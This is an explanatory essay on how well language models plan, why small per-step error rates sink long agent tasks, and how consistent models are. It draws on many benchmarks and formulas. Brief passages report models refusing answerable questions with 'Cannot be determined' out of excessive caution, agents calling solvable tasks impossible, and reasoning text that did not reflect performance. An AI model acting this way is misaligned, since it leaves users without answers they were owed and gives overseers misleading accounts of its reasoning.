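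A replication with a different model weakens that defence. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and it had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple had used for three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle was to plan.

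Lawsen's second objection was that full answers to the larger puzzles don't fit within the 64,000-token limit in Apple's tests. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 takes about 82,000. However, the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short well before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

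Some answers surely were cut short, but two findings count against this as the main explanation. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only shortened its answer would leave out moves at the end without making an illegal one near the start. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for just a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

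Other critics thought the models had the right plan and failed only in carrying it out. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, which amounts to a complete plan in compact form, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can find a plan. They also gave the models the algorithm in advance, and accuracy did not improve, which suggests that much of the problem is in execution.

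A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is good enough for somebody who uses an agent, because the agent can run it. But the puzzle is a bad test of whether a model can work out a new plan. Its solution is famous, so a model that succeeds may be recalling it, and the solution is so long and repetitive that a model that fails may have made a mistake in copying it out. Formal planning problems with many different structures are more informative.

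### Newer models on formal planning

In mid-2025 the best models were still far from dependable on planning problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reported that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning each solved 63.4% of problems across several domains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1% without reasoning, so reasoning improved its results only modestly.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) later set a much harder test, with 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a warehouse puzzle), and the routing of elevators and delivery vehicles. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some problems need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked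 every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and colleagues first published the study as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and later added newer models.

| Model or planner | Solved, usual names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
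| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, and solved only 14 fewer when the names were replaced with random strings. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. The points at which models failed in Apple's study were therefore not a fixed limit on the length of a correct plan that a language model can write, although the two studies used different puzzles.

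The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 problems about co-ordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement. This makes the plan longer than necessary but avoids the kind of clash that made the plan above invalid.

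Recognising the original problems behind the new names probably does not explain Gemini's performance. Its reasoning text often identified the domain correctly in four of the eight cases, including Sokoban, and never in the other four. Yet renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If Gemini had relied on recognition, its score should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains.

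These results probably understate what the best models can now do, since companies have released newer ones. *PetriBench* (2026) tested some of these newer models on a related skill, reasoning about a state that keeps changing. In one group of tests, Claude Opus 5 scored between 72.2% and 95.5% at extra-high reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 22.2% and 64.8% at that setting, and no higher than 11.2% at medium effort. The amount of computation a developer pays for can thus matter as much as the choice of model.

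### Planning while acting

An agent can check the state as it acts, so it doesn't have to write its whole plan in advance. In theory, this can only help, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove it for their test environment. Their argument is that an agent can read the full task description, write the same plan it would have written without acting, and then carry it out. If an agent does worse than a model that plans without acting, the cause is therefore the agent itself.

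All four models tested did worse as agents, acting step by step, than when they wrote a whole plan in advance. GPT-4o's best success rate dropped from 77.5% to 40.0%. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two-thirds of their attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help, because it saw only the same history and could not inspect the state.

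The environment ended an attempt after one impossible action, whereas many real tools would return an error and let the agent try again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also used old models without reasoning, because the prompting methods they tested were designed for such models. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026, though it may well still be true that a chance to check doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it.

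The same study included problems with no solution, such as a delivery to a city that has no truck. The systems recognised these in only 32 of 360 attempts, and in most of the others they produced a plan that could not work. They declared a solvable problem impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. An agent with this tendency would try to book a meeting in a week with no free hour instead of reporting that no time is available.

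### Proposing a plan and guaranteeing it

The best-known sceptic about planning by language models is Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group did much of this research. In a 2024 paper, the group argued that a planner needs both knowledge of the available actions, their preconditions and the usual ways of doing things, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into a sequence whose parts don't interfere with each other. Language models are an excellent source of the knowledge, but the invalid blocks plan shows how a planner can have all of it and still assemble it incorrectly.

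Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people easily miss the difference because they seldom execute the plans they read. A model's plan for a wedding, for example, looks complete until someone tries to follow it. Many reported successes came from tasks whose parts hardly interact, or from sessions in which a person noticed each conflict and asked for a correction. The models also could not reliably check their own answers. When the group asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour, letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions. The researchers therefore want models to propose plans and an outside program to accept or reject them.

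High scores don't refute the strongest form of this argument. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose final answers a program can check, and they adjust the model to make correct answers more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this in the later paper as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". This training should produce better plans, but nothing checks the model's answer to a new problem unless somebody adds a checker. A plausible explanation from the model can't replace that check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal task.

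The later scores are strong evidence against the 2024 claim that models can't plan by themselves. The group's main evidence that models were retrieving plans was that performance collapsed when the names changed. GPT-4.1 still dropped from 20 solved problems to none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its score. A system that solves 231 new problems written in random strings, some very long, is planning in any useful sense of the word.

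The claim about guarantees is much better supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems with their usual names, and Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to tell the valid plans from the invalid ones. Scorpion Maidu left more problems unsolved, 126, but a conventional planner returns no plan when it runs out of time, so its user knows it failed. A language model can instead return a 600-step plan with one impossible step somewhere in the middle.

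This claim is narrower than "LLMs can't plan", and it would be just as true of a human planner. How much it matters depends on how much harm a bad step would do and whether anyone can write the checker.

### From puzzles to open-ended work

In all these tests, somebody had written down every action, precondition and goal. The office manager with March's receipts had not done this, and the agent's first definition of a duplicate was wrong. A checker using that definition would still have approved the plan, because the plan was valid for the problem as the agent had stated it.

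An example from chemistry suggests how much can depend on this first stage. Chemists plan the synthesis of a molecule by working backwards from it to ingredients they can obtain. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) had language models translate such problems into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve. When the models translated the problems in steps, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 reached a 100% success rate. When they had to translate the chemical notation directly into PDDL, every model scored zero. In both cases, the planner could solve the problem only if it was described correctly.

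Ordinary work is easier than the puzzles in other ways. Its names are usually meaningful, which helps language models, though a company's internal codes and abbreviations may have much the same effect as the random strings. Many mistakes are also easy to recover from. An agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error and can look elsewhere, so it can do useful work with a plan that VAL would reject. It can't recover this way after sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, so the preconditions for those steps are worth writing down and checking even when the rest of the task is too vague to formalise.

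## Why do small error rates cause long tasks to fail?

An agent with a valid plan can still make mistakes carrying it out, and a longer plan gives it more chances to do so. Suppose the agent with March's receipts reads each one correctly 99% of the time. The chance that it reads all 49 correctly is 0.99^49, or about 61%. About two runs in five would contain at least one misread receipt, although someone who spot-checked a few receipts would probably find nothing wrong.

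### The basic formula

Let p be the chance of getting one step right. Assume that p is the same for every step, that the steps are independent (a mistake on one doesn't change the odds on the next), and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then

success = p × p × … × p = pᵗ

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

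t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the length is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% length, the number of steps at which the chance of completing a task falls to 50%. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% increases that length from 69 steps to 138, even though it adds only half a point to a score on one-step questions, a gain that is easy to dismiss as noise.

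### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to tokens to argue that language models are a dead end. If e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

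The same formula also has a much more hopeful implication. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the length of task a model can finish can keep doubling while its accuracy per step barely rises. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% increases the length it can finish half the time from 69 steps to 138 to 277. Progress on long tasks can therefore be fast even while progress on short tests slows.

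Both conclusions follow from the algebra. For any fixed p below 1, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer, but a developer whose task takes 500 steps only needs an error rate low enough for 500 steps. The disagreement is about how low training can push the error rate and whether the formula's assumptions hold.

The argument that errors compound exponentially relies on assumptions that fit token generation poorly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. The last is the least plausible, because a model can write a wrong sentence and then correct it, as reasoning models often do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which develops a formal version of the argument, has to assume that later tokens never undo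 an earlier error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a different objection, that errors cluster in a few key tokens. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_other are the error rates on key and other tokens, and e_other is tiny. Long answers can stay reliable only if k grows more slowly than n. If the number of clever choices a proof needs grows in proportion to its length, the proof's chance of being right still falls exponentially.

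Results since 2024 favour the reply to LeCun. Several of the valid plans in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests had more than 200 steps. Even at five tokens a step, a model with a 1% error rate per token would have about one chance in 23,000 of writing a 200-step plan without an error. LeCun's argument also describes a failure to execute a plan, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) observes, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can find one.

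### Testing whether accuracy stays constant

The formula is more plausible for the steps an agent takes, which are much larger than tokens. To test it, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. If "river" is 25 and "chair" is −40, a model that receives "river" and then "chair" should answer 25 and then −15. The model is given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any mistake is a mistake in execution.

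The researchers ran models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, well below its accuracy at the start.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically lower the later scores. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. The models could look up numbers in the dictionary, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running sum of numbers given to them directly, and worst when they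 also had to look the numbers up.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because the context fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the conversation before turn 100 to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. If every earlier answer is correct and the model still does worse than on turn 1, the cause is the length of the context. If the model does even worse with planted errors, the errors caused the further drop, because the length hasn't changed. The researchers call the effect of these errors self-conditioning.

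The researchers found both effects, but only long-context decline shrank as models got larger. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Self-conditioning persisted, and even these models did worse as the researchers planted more errors in the history. The suggested explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency helps a model pick up a task from a few correct examples.

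Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake, because it depends on mistakes already in the context. It therefore can't explain why the first mistake came so early in the running-sum task. It affects the outcome only in tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake, though there are many of these.

The evidence from realistic tasks is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard.

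*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failed actions in an agent's history make it more likely to fail later. In a simulated household, the model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions in the history, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could account for much of that gap, since they can cause both more failed actions and more failed runs. So the researchers paused unfinished runs, inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the household, and let the agent continue with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

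Three failed actions lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points, but three neutral turns lowered it by almost six, so about two-thirds of the drop came from having more text in the context. Across all the settings, the errors themselves lowered the success rate by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. This is good evidence that self-conditioning happens in agents and that its effect is much smaller than the raw gap between clean and error-filled runs.

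One remedy is to delete failures from the agent's history. When Wang and colleagues removed one, the success rate rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. This is safe if the failed action had no effect, but *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that it does harm when the agent has already saved a wrong value. If the receipts agent has written £78 instead of £18 in its notes file, deleting the record of that step leaves the wrong amount in the file and removes the agent's best clue to the error.

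### Reasoning before answering

In the running-sum task, reasoning removed self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training may have taught these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the models may treat each turn afresh because the software drops their earlier reasoning from the context. Asking models without such training to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

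Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single reply. In these 2025 tests, the largest models without reasoning could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with a success rate of at least 80%. If the basic formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in every 9,750 steps. An agent with a code tool could add the numbers with a one-line program, so these scores are mainly useful as a guide to how models handle steps that a program can't do for them.

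Later experiments show that reasoning doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. With one wrong solution in the context, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not fix this. On a number puzzle, the models' answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written without seeing it.

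The strongest models in the study lost little accuracy. On the same mathematics problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, though each lost about four to six points on another set. Cheng and colleagues tested these two only on competition mathematics. In the running-sum task, a model has little need to examine its old answers, but in this study it had to examine a failed attempt at the problem it was solving. An agent that debugs its own code also has to examine its failed attempts, so the results from *Contextual Drag* are probably the better guide to how it will perform.

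Reasoning models also make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The model got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested with chains of 48 and 96 steps.

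The main cause was the longer lists of numbers that came with the longer chains, although on Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens to the prompt. When Zhao gave that model the second half of the long chain as a separate task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate returned to the level of the short chain. So p depends partly on the whole task, and it can be lower from early on in a long one. Splitting a long task can therefore help in a way the basic formula doesn't predict, as long as a person or program has checked the value at the split.

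Current models still do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (in Anthropic's Claude Code harness) scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the harness affects how fast performance drops as well as how high it starts.

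### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so it helps to measure their length in time. METR had people do a range of software and research tasks, and used the time they took as the length of each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results fitted a very simple rule: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. This is the basic formula again, with minutes in place of steps. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life h, the length at which it succeeds half the time:

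success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The rule also gives the task length for any other success rate. Setting success to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32h, so the 80% length is about a third of the half-life. As a rough check, three stretches with an 80% chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or about one half. Similarly, the 90% length is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% length about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

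METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. With a constant failure rate, it would be only about three times shorter, so the agents did worse on short tasks than their results on longer ones would predict.

People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the predicted success rate at 12 hours was about 6%, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but adds that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

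### How recovery changes the curve

Suppose that an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. If xₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₜ + r(1 − xₜ)

When r = 0, this is the basic formula. When r is above zero, the chance of success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. For example, if e is 1%, an agent that can't recover has a 50% chance of success after 69 steps, while one with an r of 10% has leveled off at about 91%. For systems that have a program to check their work, Miranda proposes fitting this kind of model to real results instead of using LeCun's formula.

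Self-conditioning has the opposite effect. If the agent's own mistakes make it less likely to get back on track, reducing r from 10% to 2%, success levels off at only 67%. The error rate before the first mistake and the chance of a flawless run are the same in both cases.

Some errors are permanent, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. If one error in ten is permanent, the success rate again falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but at about a tenth of the original speed, and it reaches 50% at around 700 steps. A developer can therefore gain more on very long tasks by guarding the few irreversible steps than by making every step slightly more accurate.

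How often agents recover from errors depends heavily on the information in their context. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process 400 records one at a time and number each answer. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one number in its history by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

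The model correctly added one at each of those later steps, but the answers stayed wrong. Checking each step on its own would have missed the problem. Even adding context that looked useful could cause it. When Serval listed the codes of earlier records before each new one, the model lost count in all 20 runs.

Agents can also fail to recover from an error when the necessary information is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. All 95 runs failed, so these figures don't give a general recovery rate.

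### Does the failure rate rise or fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

success = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% length is about 15% of the 50% length, which is closer to METR's measurements than the third that a constant rate predicts.

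A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within each task, so the data don't show that an agent becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 100 minutes for half of the tasks and 10 minutes for the other, harder half. Average success is 72% for tasks of 10 minutes, so a single constant rate would predict 26% at 40 minutes. The actual average is 41%, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

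Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has since proved that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Running the same tasks repeatedly gives more information, and Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data suggest that the rate rises. That conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one. Zhao's arithmetic experiments found that they can be harder, so nobody yet knows how the failure rate changes within real tasks.

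The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% success but a large one near 99%. For an agent with a 50% length of one hour, the 99% length is 52 seconds with a constant failure rate and about three seconds with the newer curve at k = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the newer curve and, according to Ord, gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. Ord considers the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain", so a developer who needs that level of reliability has to test for it directly. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would take about 300 attempts without a failure to support a success rate of 99%.

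## Do agents contradict themselves?

A reader can spot a contradiction in an agent's report without checking the source material. If an agent writes that it matched all 49 receipts, and two lines later that it couldn't read six of them, at least one statement is false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. If the agent misreads a receipt for £18 as £78, somebody has to look at the receipt to find the mistake.

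### Four kinds of logical consistency

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the first three kinds of consistency in this table and gives the examples for them. The letters p, q and r stand for statements.

| Kind | Requirement | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | Answering "yes" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" |
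| Implication | If p implies q, anyone who accepts p must accept q | Accepting that a material is iron but denying that it is metal |
| Transitivity | If p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r | Accepting that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denying that a magpie has wings |
| Equivalent wordings | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | Answering "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" but "no" to "Is it false that cats are not mammals?" |

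The albatross and magpie answers came from real models, Llama 2 and Macaw, which are old by now.

These requirements don't depend on the facts. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), which had models play a game of twenty questions, counts two answers as contradictory if they can't both be true, whether or not either one is. A model could be consistent and completely wrong. An agent can also contradict itself by saying one thing and doing another.

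### Accurate but inconsistent

Suppose a model answers many questions, each asked in five equivalent wordings, and gets 98% of the answers right. If it gives the same wrong answer to all five wordings of 2% of the questions, it never contradicts itself. If each wrong answer falls on a different question, it contradicts itself on 10% of the questions. The average score is 98% in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the model contradicts itself.

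Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured logical consistency with 350 families of questions, each containing a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, says that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which has the same meaning, so the correct answer is still yes. Another asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer is no. A model passes a family only if it answers all five versions correctly.

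Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. In at least 38% of the families, it got the base question right and another version wrong. Putting a question into the passive voice made almost no difference, but the model got both the base question and its contrapositive right in only 72.4% of the families that had a contrapositive. The inconsistency came mostly from changes in logical form and much less from unfamiliar phrasing.

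Without reasoning, the larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families. It did worst on nested negation, at 50%. In one of these questions, the model must say whether the statement that cats are mammals is still true with three negations in front of it. Gu and Chen did not test people on these questions, and few office managers write instructions like this, so the 50% is a poor guide to ordinary work. The contrapositive is more relevant because company rules often take that form ("if it isn't on the approved list, we don't pay it").

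Reasoning had mixed effects. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini passed 85.4% of the families. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on questions with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), and its overall score stayed at 86.6%. The new failures came from excessive caution, as the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, always wrongly. Wrongly declaring a question unanswerable is a fault, but in an agent it will probably do less harm than asserting contradictory answers. Without the quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 97.7% of the families. Merely asking the models to think step by step changed their scores by at most 1.4 points.

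*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested consistency more directly by asking models the same question several times. It used questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a changed answer. Frontier models did well on this test too, rarely contradicting themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task often contradicted themselves, sometimes taking incompatible positions on AI safety. Researchers make such models for experiments, so commercial models with extra training may not have the same problem, but it would be sensible to check.

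### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also answer one question correctly and fail a very similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ in names, order or layout but not in difficulty. Each model answered each question six times, without tools.

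The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries, four at each of the four variants, had to be right.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to get all 16 tries right. If it had a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on a few questions. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and got the other three right every time, which is hard to attribute to a missing ability.

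The 85.8% does not measure contradiction, because two variants can have different correct answers, and a model can miss one without contradicting its answer to the other. About half of the shortfall across all 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent. The researchers also selected questions that had already made some model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 tries right 83% to 97% of the time, which is a better guide for an agent that works with text. Consistency is harder for agents that repeat whole tasks, because each run has many steps.

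### Ordering things and spotting contradictions

Another way to find contradictions is to ask about every pair in a set. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models which of two works of art came first, for all the pairs among 20 works. They drew an arrow from the earlier work to the later one for each answer. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and no set of dates could make all three answers true. The inconsistency score is roughly the share of arrows that somebody would have to reverse to get rid of every loop:

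inconsistency = reversed arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

With N = 20 there are 190 pairs, so eight reversed arrows give a score of about 4%. GPT-4o, which doesn't use reasoning, scored 4.2%. The small reasoning models o4-mini and o1-mini did worse, scoring 14.7% and 21.9%. This is probably because they lacked the facts, since Lin and colleagues found that models gave different dates for the same event in different answers. When the prompt contained everything needed to work out the relations in a family of 11 people, o4-mini got only 2.0% of the relations wrong, while GPT-4o got 13.7% wrong.

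The gap was much larger when the information was contradictory. Lin and colleagues gave the models 380 descriptions of places whose positions couldn't all be true, and told them to point out any inconsistency. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o presumably gave an answer even though the premises allowed none. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model and much larger than o1-mini, caught only 58% of the inconsistencies.

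So o1-mini contradicted itself about dates more often than GPT-4o, but was six times as likely to notice a contradiction in material it was given. Noticing contradictions may matter more for an agent, since it can look up dates but has to notice for itself when two of its files contradict each other. The instructions in this test mentioned that there might be a contradiction, which an office manager's request usually wouldn't.

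### Stated belief and choice

An agent might put the chance of an illness at 10% and then order treatment for it. The two can be consistent, because the treatment may be harmless and the illness deadly. To test whether a model's choices fit its stated beliefs, researchers have to separate its beliefs from its preferences.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then gave it the same case in a separate context and asked for a decision, so it couldn't simply match its earlier answer. They used two tests, neither of which assumes anything about how the model weighs costs and benefits:

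- They predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the model's decision to see whether the prediction improved. If it did, the decision reflected information that the stated probability had left out.
- They checked whether the model's choices moved in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose, towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has the condition.

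The decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict a model's actions, especially in highly capable models.

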